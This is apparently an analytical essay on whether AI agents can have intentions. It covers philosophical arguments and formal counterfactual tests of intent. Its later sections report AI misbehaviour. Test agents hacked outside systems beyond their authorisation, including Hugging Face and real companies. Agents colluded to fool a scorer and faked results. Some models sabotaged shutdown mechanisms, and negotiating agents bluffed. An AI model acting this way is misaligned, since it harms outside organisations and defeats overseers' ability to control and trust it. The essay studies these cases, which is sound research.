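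In the same paper, List responds to the objection that an AI system is "just an algorithm". A person is also just a brain and body at one level of description, and an agent at another. To decide which level explains an act, List asks what made the difference to it. The factory agent's goal of finishing the run explains the act if the agent would have left the safety system alone without that goal, and if with the goal it would still have switched the system off in slightly different circumstances. The exact calculations inside the computer then do not explain the act, because many slightly different calculations would have led to the same result.

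List would not extend this to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, since engineers can explain those just as well without mentioning choices. He would extend it to a system so complex that explaining it without mentioning goals is practically impossible. Agency then seems to depend on how well engineers can explain a machine, which might stop being an agent once they understood it better. Dennett's Martians suggest a solution, because the pattern exists even when an observer doesn't need it to explain the system.

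### Borrowed meaning

Searle thought that all of this missed the difference between having a mind and behaving as if one had. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he does not understand a word. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding, or for any other state that is about something. In his view, any meaning that a computer's output seems to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. The factory agent's note "switch off the safety system" would then be about the safety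 system only in the way that the warning sign on the wall is about the press.

He thinks giving the computer eyes and limbs would not help. Suppose some of the symbols come from a robot's camera and some of the man's replies move its legs. The man does not know this and still only matches shapes.

A more serious reply is that the man is only one component of a system, which also includes the rule book and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that a system running inside a man can understand only what he understands. List points out that people attribute free choices to a person and not to the person's brain, even though the brain does the processing. Searle also objected that the only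 evidence for a second mind in the man is the correct answers, and that whether correct answers are enough is the point in dispute. That seems fair, so neither the thought experiment nor the reply settles whether the system understands Chinese.

Searle was writing about programs whose programmers supplied the knowledge by hand, such as what usually happens in a restaurant, whereas language models acquire theirs in training. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered this record, the model's moves changed. Nobody had put the record there or was using it to follow a game, so it is hard to argue that its connection to the board existed only in people's minds. Searle could still call it a pattern of symbols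 that means nothing to the machine. Freire and colleagues also doubt that such findings amount to understanding, partly because information can be present in a network without the network using it. The alterations showed that the Othello model did use its record, but a board game is much simpler than the real world.

Searle accepted that a machine could have intentions, because he thought brains were machines. He considered it a scientific question whether something made of other materials could have the same powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers by itself. His argument therefore depends on brains having some further power that produces meaning, which he did not identify.

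### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, brings Searle's objection to today's language models and connects it to responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to treat its actions as its own.
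3. Free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility, consists of having these abilities.
4. Language models have neither.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

The first premise explains why nobody blames a person for harm done during an epileptic seizure, since the movements express no commitment. For the second, Keshet contrasts a person with a thermometer. If there is no dog in the yard, someone who thinks there is one is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because the reading means nothing to it.

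Keshet's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Keshet defends by describing how the models work. Once a model has computed which pieces of text are likely to come next, a procedure called *sampling* picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet denies that this is choice, because picking at random is not deciding and does not make anyone the author of an act. List, who thinks that AI systems could have free will, also denies that free will requires unpredictability. But this shows little about intention, because operators can turn the randomness off by always taking the most likely piece of text, and an AI agent can still plan and carry out a task. If the agent chooses anything, the choice lies in what makes one course of action more likely than another.

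Keshet also writes that training teaches a model to predict human text and does not involve sampling. That describes only the first stage of training. Developers also train many agents through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces attempts by sampling and the successful ones are rewarded. These rewards shape a system partly by the results of its actions, which looks more like acquiring a goal than learning which words go together. This does not show that the goal means anything to the machine.

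Another of his reasons is that models learn words only in relation to other words. He extends this to models that also process images, because studies find that these models rely too heavily on text. But Chai and Railton note that acting in the world can also correct an agent's picture of it, because the results may differ from what the agent expected.

Keshet answers three rival views in an appendix, including Dennett's and functionalism. He replies to Dennett that the intentional stance is a way to predict a system and does not establish what the system is. Dennett would have denied that there was anything more to establish, so the reply amounts to rejecting his view. Keshet replies to functionalists that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about how a system's internal states cause one another and its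 behaviour, which can differ between systems with identical outputs. Keshet's reply works better against people who judge by behaviour alone.

His third reply is to compatibilists, who think that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, so long as the agent was responding to reasons. Keshet accepts this account of freedom but says that statistical correlations govern what language models do, and that the models never recognise a reason as a reason. List's distinction between levels is a problem for the claim about correlations, because electrical signals govern what a brain does and people still respond to reasons. An experiment could partly settle whether the factory agent responds to reasons, by telling it that a worker is inside the press and seeing whether it stops the line. The claim about recognising reasons is harder to test, because an agent might stop the line without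 grasping *why* a worker's safety matters, which Regan's moral agents can grasp but his tiger cannot.

Keshet adds that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and defend breaking them in another. People do this too, but they can notice the conflict and decide which view to stand by, whereas Keshet thinks a model has no view of its own.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) also denies that language models make commitments, but for a reason that does not depend on how they work. On his account, making a commitment means having a certain standing among others, who can demand a justification and impose penalties. Some models can report on their own internal states to a limited and unreliable extent, but this does not answer his argument, because he holds that no ability gives a system that standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could.

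These arguments may well show that language models are not responsible for what they do, but they are much weaker evidence that the models intend nothing. A tiger makes no promises and is accountable to nobody, yet it stalks a villager in order to catch him. Only Keshet's claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model would also rule out intention, and he bases that claim on Searle's argument and a description of training that omits reinforcement learning.

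### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid the question of minds. In their account, a system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which an observer describes it. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a set threshold for acceptable behaviour, and evil if any of them does not. Floridi and Sanders did not require free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can also be moral agents.

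This definition would let investigators identify the factory agent as the source of a wrong, and correct it or shut it down, without first settling whether it has a mind. But the definition is very easy to meet. A spam filter that learns from its users might qualify, and it would count as evil if it once hid a message that the threshold required it to deliver. The tiger would also count as evil if the threshold forbids killing people. Floridi and Sanders themselves described the larger class of moral agents as the main disadvantage of their approach.

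Most writers would call such a system a source of harm and keep "moral agent" for something that can be responsible. The definition also doesn't help identify intentional harm, because a system can cross the threshold by accident. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Dennett held that being an intentional system is necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. AI systems could then be intentional systems without being moral agents, much like infants and complex animals.

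### Does intention require consciousness?

If intention requires consciousness, present AI systems probably intend nothing. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, taken before today's chatbots, in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

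Human intentions do not seem to require consciousness at every moment. A poisoner who decides on Monday to act on Friday still intends to do it while asleep on Wednesday. A driver whose mind is elsewhere may brake in order to avoid a cyclist. One could reply that both people can be conscious, and that something that has never been conscious is different. List sees no reason to include the capacity for consciousness in the definition of agency. In his view, observers can establish agency from outside, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the subject. He accepts that the two may normally occur together in animals. *AI Wellbeing* also questions defining belief and desire by a tendency to have certain experiences.

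Keshet's argument may depend on consciousness more than he admits. He says it takes no side on what ultimately produces meaning, but it is hard to see how a state could mean something "to the system itself" if the system had no experience.

The case for requiring consciousness is stronger for blame than for intention. Someone who blames a person usually hopes the person will feel guilt or regret. A system without experiences could feel neither, though it might still have acted on purpose.

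### What would hold the intention?

Even if the factory agent's behaviour reveals an intention, it is not obvious whether that intention belongs to the language model, the character the model plays, or the whole agent, including its instructions, records and tools.

Most specific intentions are hard to attribute to the model itself. Copies of one model can work for both the buyer and the seller in a negotiation, and if their intentions belonged to the model, it would be trying to push the price down and up at once. The copies do share tendencies, such as looking for ways around obstacles, and these may lead to different intentions in different settings.

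Shanahan and colleagues suggest understanding a chatbot's conversation as role play. As Freire and colleagues explain, this lets people describe what the system does without assuming a self behind its words. The model might play a careful engineer under one set of instructions and a reckless one under another. Perhaps the factory agent did not intend to disable anything, just as an actor who plays Macbeth does not intend to kill anyone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the actor has aims of his own offstage and uses a prop dagger, while the agent's commands reached real equipment. If a performance includes finding the controls, switching off a real safety system and checking that it stays off, a functionalist will see no difference between playing the part and having the intention.

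The remaining candidate is the whole agent. List would choose it too, since he attributes free will to the complete system and not to the computer that runs it. The whole agent receives the order, keeps the plan and finds out what happened. If the operators replaced the model halfway through the night and the new one read the notes and carried on, the plan would continue, much as a company's plan can continue under a new manager.

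One objection is that people gave the order. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that such machines do not act on their own and are better seen as partners in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. List replies that an agent that acts only when prompted is still an agent while it acts, like an animal that hibernates the rest of the time. A hired killer's goal also comes from somebody else, and he still intends the death. Also, nobody ordered the factory agent to disable the safety system; that was its own sub-goal.

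Whether the intention belongs to the agent or to the model it is built on also matters in practice. If the agent disables safety systems only when it is instructed to put the deadline above everything else, an engineer can start by rewriting the instructions. If the same model does so under many different instructions, the tendency probably comes from its training, and every other agent built on that model may share it.

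## How could intention be tested in a machine?

The rough test for the poisoners was to imagine that the family survives and ask whether the plan has failed. Computer scientists usually imagine instead that the outcome was certain to happen anyway. On this approach, an agent intended the outcome if that certainty would have removed its reason for acting. If the family were going to die that night whatever anyone did, the heir would have no reason to pump the poisoned water, so he intended their deaths. The hired man would still pump it for his wages.

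### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In their model, an agent assigns a probability to each possible result of an action and a number, called *utility*, that measures how good the result would be. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. The agent intends the action itself only if it had an alternative, so a person who has an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because they couldn't have done otherwise.

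In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50 units. If either death were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb, so he would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove his reason. Here that set contains both deaths. Requiring the smallest set excludes by-products.

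The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the investigator compares this job with having no job, the man intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the comparison is with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, since he would have had the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

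In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues developed the approach using *structural causal influence models*. Such a model is a diagram of an agent's decision, the events around it and the utility the agent receives. Arrows run from causes to effects, with a rule for how each effect depends on its causes. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Arrows lead from his decision to the payout and from the payout to his utility. Another arrow leads from his decision to the car, but none leads from the car to anything he values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility.

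Having such a path is not sufficient. The full definition compares *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation the agent might observe. An agent intends an outcome in particular circumstances if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with circumstances in which it occurs under the agent's policy.
2. Some alternative policy would earn at least as much expected utility if, in those circumstances, those outcomes turned out just as they do under the agent's actual policy.
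3. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the second condition.

The circumstances matter because an agent can get what it wants by luck. Suppose an algorithm recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm does not intend this viewing because it could not have influenced it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition wrongly implies the opposite. It allows an agent to intend only the best outcome it considers possible, so if a sleeping user is the best outcome for the algorithm, the algorithm intends the viewing only when the user is asleep.

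The diagram has to represent the world as the agent sees it. A nervous man driving to murder his uncle may lose control of the car and kill a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

### Stealing the answers

Suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for passing a test and nothing for failing. It passes 30% of the time by working honestly and 90% of the time by breaking into someone else's server to take the answers, which always damages the server. Honest work earns 3 points on average and the break-in earns 9, so the agent breaks in. To find out what it intended, we take each result of the break-in in turn, suppose it would happen whatever the agent did, and check whether honest work would then earn at least as many points as the break-in.

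| What happens whichever option the agent chooses | Break-in | Honest work | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 9 | 3 | – |
| It passes as often as with the break-in | 9 | 9 | Yes, as its end |
| It gets the answers as often as with the break-in | 9 | 9.3 | Yes, as a means |
| The server suffers the damage | 9 | 3 | No, a side effect |

The 9.3 arises because an honest agent that also received the answers 90% of the time would pass in all of those cases and in 30% of the rest. That makes 93%, if the two chances are independent. An agent guaranteed the answers has no reason to break in, while one guaranteed only the damage has as much reason as before. Guaranteeing the damage as well as the answers changes nothing, because the answers alone remove the reason to break in.

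Now suppose that the server displays its answers on a public error page when it crashes, and that the agent crashes it to read them. If the server were going to crash anyway, an honest agent could read the answers too. The points and the damage are the same as before, but the agent now intends the damage as a means of getting the answers.

The result also depends on how the investigator draws the diagram. Someone who treats "breaking in and damaging the server" as a single event would conclude that the agent intended all of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same problem with a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a loop, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, they intend his death. Halpern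 and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable suits someone who cannot imagine the man surviving. The old dispute about the soldier shoved on to a grenade therefore becomes a dispute about how many variables to use.

### Side effects in legal definitions

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent did not intend the damage, even if it knew that the damage was certain. English murder law, by contrast, can treat a death as intended if the person who caused it foresaw it as virtually certain. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a man who bombs an airliner for the insurance money, and found that he does not directly intend the passengers' deaths. Lawyers say that he intends them *obliquely*, because he foresees them as virtually certain.

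Ashton's formal definition of oblique intent uses a probability threshold. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds the threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The agent that breaks into the server always damages it, so it obliquely intends the damage. Suppose instead that only a successful break-in causes damage, and that 90% of attempts succeed. An attempt then has a 90% chance of causing damage, which is below a threshold of 95%. But damage is certain if the break-in succeeds, so the agent still obliquely intends it.

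Ashton also drew definitions from case law that do not require any particular mathematical model. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. It also directly intends any step that the result requires. The aim can be *implicit*, meaning only that the agent had an alternative it considered less likely to cause the result. Ashton justifies this by arguing that a sane person who fires a loaded gun at someone's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them.

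Read literally, though, the implicit-aim clause covers too much. The agent would count as having *directly* intended the damage to the server, because honest work was less likely to cause it. Most foreseen side effects would count as directly intended for the same reason. The gun example is convincing because it is hard to think of another reason to fire, but the agent had an obvious other reason to break in.

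Another of Ashton's definitions covers *ulterior intent*, a present commitment to do something later if a certain condition arises. An agent whose fixed policy is to break into a server whenever honest work looks hopeless has this intent before it is tested. Ashton points out the awkward consequence that, under the English law of attempts, such a system might already be committing an offence when its owner switches it on.

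### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers can't read an AI agent's beliefs and utilities directly from its network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which investigators guarantee an outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when it gains by switching, though real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

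Their clearest example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally finds a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Researchers trained one agent on these levels, then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so by the behavioural test it had never intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course when the coin moved, so by the same test it did intend to get it. Both agents run to the right and get the coin on an ordinary level, so the difference shows only when the coin is moved.

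Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple". When the researchers told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

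In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, like the driver who did not recognise his uncle. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional. In a chat, investigators can guarantee an outcome only by adding words, which may have other effects. An agent with tools allows a cleaner test, because investigators can put the answers in its own folder and see whether it leaves the server alone.

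It can be hard to tell whether a language model's behaviour has changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that these agents have no fixed list of possible actions, since their actions are implicit in the text they produce. They propose comparing the high-level features of what an agent does instead of its exact words. Two runs may also differ by chance because of sampling, so one changed reply proves little. But investigators can restart copies of an agent from the same point hundreds of times, which they can't do with a person or a wild animal.

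*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that allows a verdict of "not enough evidence", which suits a courtroom better than a forced choice between intended and unintended. The method scores how strongly an agent's behaviour worked towards an outcome (the "intention quotient") and roughly how much the agent could influence that outcome (its agency). If the agency is too low, or the quotient falls between an upper and a lower threshold, investigators generate variations on the original scenario and assess the agent again.

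Very simple systems can also pass the behavioural test. If someone lights a fire that warms a cold room, the thermostat turns the heating off, so the definition, read literally, implies that the thermostat had intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. The test can therefore show which outcome a system was pursuing, but not whether pursuing an outcome in this way is enough for intention, which Searle and Dennett disagreed about.

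### Agents that do not plan ahead

Some learning agents cannot foresee the results of their actions. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn rewards without building a model of how the world works. Once trained, it reacts to each situation much as an experienced driver brakes at a red light, without working out what would happen otherwise.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions. The title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Philosophers have argued that people's habitual actions can be intentional. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, much like Davidson, explains intending a result as wanting it and believing that the action might bring it about. Ashton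 and Franklin suggest that an agent's reward can stand in for wanting, and its experience of what led to reward for believing.

They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Duff also offers a test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the reward they will get, so a result that falls short of the estimate might count as a failure.

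One objection is that an agent can hardly act in order to cause a result it cannot predict. The law also excuses *automatism*, such as harm done while sleepwalking. Ashton and Franklin think the closer legal comparison for fast thinking is provocation, which can reduce a person's guilt but does not remove it. They conclude that a model-free agent may have intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it, because training there connected its actions to their results.

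The comparison with human habits is weaker than it looks. On the account that Ashton and Franklin cite, a habitual action is intentional partly because the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, and a model-free agent never did. Examining the training environment is more useful, but it may not give an answer. If every break-in during training both produced the answers and damaged the server, nothing in the agent's experience distinguished the two results. Similarly, the first CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level, and only separating them showed which one it was pursuing.

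### Persistence and bluffing

People often infer intention from persistence. If someone tries the front door, then the back door, then a window, they probably mean to get in. Gervais and Nay looked for the same pattern in AI agents. They told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job with missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and sometimes started again in another programming language. It succeeded more often with all four faults at once than in the mildest trials, apparently because small repairs wouldn't work and it had to find a new approach.

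In their second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer was told to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed. Although nobody had told them to bluff, the agents made extreme opening offers and cited budget limits and costs that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

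Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay see this as further evidence of how much such systems do on their own. It is also a reason for caution, because an AI system made the initial judgments about how other AI agents had behaved.

The first experiment shows that the agent kept working on its assigned task, which is what developers train such systems to do. Ward and colleagues' test would add trials in which a working server already exists, to see whether the agent stops. The invented budget limits are more interesting because the agents chose that tactic themselves. But human negotiators often say their budget is tight, and the agents may only have been imitating them. To check this, researchers could have the seller offer its lowest price at once. If the buyer still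 claimed a budget limit, it probably wasn't doing so to get a better price.

Experiments on shutdown raise the same question about goals and instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance stopped when the researchers stated that allowing shutdown took priority.

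That is good evidence that the model was not trying to preserve itself in this case. The sabotage could still have been intentional, because an agent can take its goal from somebody else and intend the means it chooses, as the hired killer does. The wording of the prompt helps to show where the model's goal came from and how easily people can change that goal.

### Scoring functional intentionality

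Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how much a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators would give it up to four points for each of five features:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody asked for
- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions
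- coherence, or choosing means that fit its ends

The average places a system at one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). In Chiappetta and Mahari's hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They would respond by requiring a lawyer to approve important clauses and limiting what the system can change by itself. They argue that developers can lower the score by design, for example by giving a system less memory or fewer tools.

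Nobody has validated the scale yet, as Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge. Different evaluators may give different scores, and a system might behave differently during an evaluation than in use. Averaging hides differences that matter for intent. A system with 4 points each for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and none for foresight would also score 3.0, although it anticipates none of the harm it does. Even an accurate score would describe only what a system is generally like. It might help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but it could not show whether the agent intended to damage a server on a particular occasion.

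### Can investigators trust what an agent writes?

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be a full or accurate record of what produced the action. The English trial judge told jurors that they could not look inside the defendant's head, and reading an agent's written reasoning may not let investigators do the equivalent for a machine.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which models often based their answers on a hint planted in the question without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The paper also reports that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and that their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints too, and notes that reasoning can appear faithful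 while omitting key factors. So if an agent's notes never mention the damage to the server, that is weak evidence that it did not foresee the damage.

An agent's written reasoning does affect what it does, however. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents' reasoning about their next move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that a different move was correct. If the agent had been less than 70% likely to make its original move, the sentence changed its preferred move every time. Even if the agent had been at least 95% likely to make it, the sentence did so in 62.5% of cases. But the researchers wrote that sentence, so the result does not show that an agent's own reasoning reports everything that influenced it.

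*Position* (2026) describes a test in which investigators change the factor that an agent called decisive and see whether the agent then behaves as its reasoning implies. For example, if an agent wrote that it broke into a server only because it needed the answers, investigators can run the task again with the answers supplied. If the agent still breaks in, its stated reason was false or incomplete.

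This kind of check works less well for testing what an agent merely knew, and oblique intent depends on that knowledge. An agent that does not care about the server will break in whether or not it expects the damage, so investigators cannot tell from its behaviour what it expected. They would have to rely on what the agent wrote, question a copy of it, or look inside the model for a record of the expected damage, as researchers did when they found a representation of the board inside the Othello model.

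## What have AI systems done that would look intentional in a person?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. If a person had done the same, almost everyone would assume the break-in was deliberate and ask only what it was for. In several of these cases, unlike in human crimes, investigators have reasoning written at the time of the act and copies of the agent that they can run again.

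### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a practice program and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages and get online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

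The main victim was Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

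In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a somewhat different goal. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the exercises were impossible, and the agents had soon worked out how to produce the right flags without solving them, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because an AI system sorted the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

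On either account, the break-in was a means, because an agent that already had the solutions and the scorer's code would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. The loss of confidential data was close to a means too, since the agents broke in to read what was there. The repair work was a side effect, because the plan would have worked just as well if nothing had needed repair.

The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the flags they already had. The break-in was still intentional, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a painting does so on purpose even if the owner has already sold it.

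The agents' reasoning also suggests that they recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the transcripts they examined that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, over 90% joined in. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

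Some agents worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, apparently all from small trials. The faked results are better evidence of planning than of the guilty conscience they would suggest in a person, because the agents wrote almost entirely about deceiving the automatic scorer and hardly ever about hiding anything from people.

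Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, so the simplest explanation, that each agent wanted to pass its own exercise, doesn't explain everything they did. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", though that agent had no authority to approve it. OpenAI lists the adoption of goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. The group had some features of List's companies, such as shared aims and a division of labour, but its members often got in each other's way.

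### Break-ins during Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had to find a flag hidden on a machine in a fictional network. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

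Three models then attacked real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked that instead. It did so in four separate runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually wrote that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
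- An unreleased research model broke into a company that had nothing to do with the exercise. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In each case the model appears to have broken in as a means of getting the flag, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. It is less clear whether the models intended to harm anyone *real*. A soldier on a training exercise who fires live rounds, believing they are blanks, intends to fire but not to wound anyone. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that everything around it was simulated, it harmed the security company through the same kind of mistake.

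Anthropic at first explained the incidents in much the same way, saying in July that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September the company withdrew its July explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

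Mythos 5 is the main reason for the change. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

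So the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation apparently did little to explain the attack, and the model may have adopted that belief because it allowed the task to continue. Someone who convinces himself that a gun is loaded with blanks because he wants to keep firing has a much weaker excuse than the soldier.

When researchers added clues to the reruns that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Its assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have mattered, which makes its behaviour look somewhat better. The research model looked worse in the reruns, because it continued the attack in most of them after stopping of its own accord in the original run. A single run can therefore make a model's tendencies look better or worse than they are.

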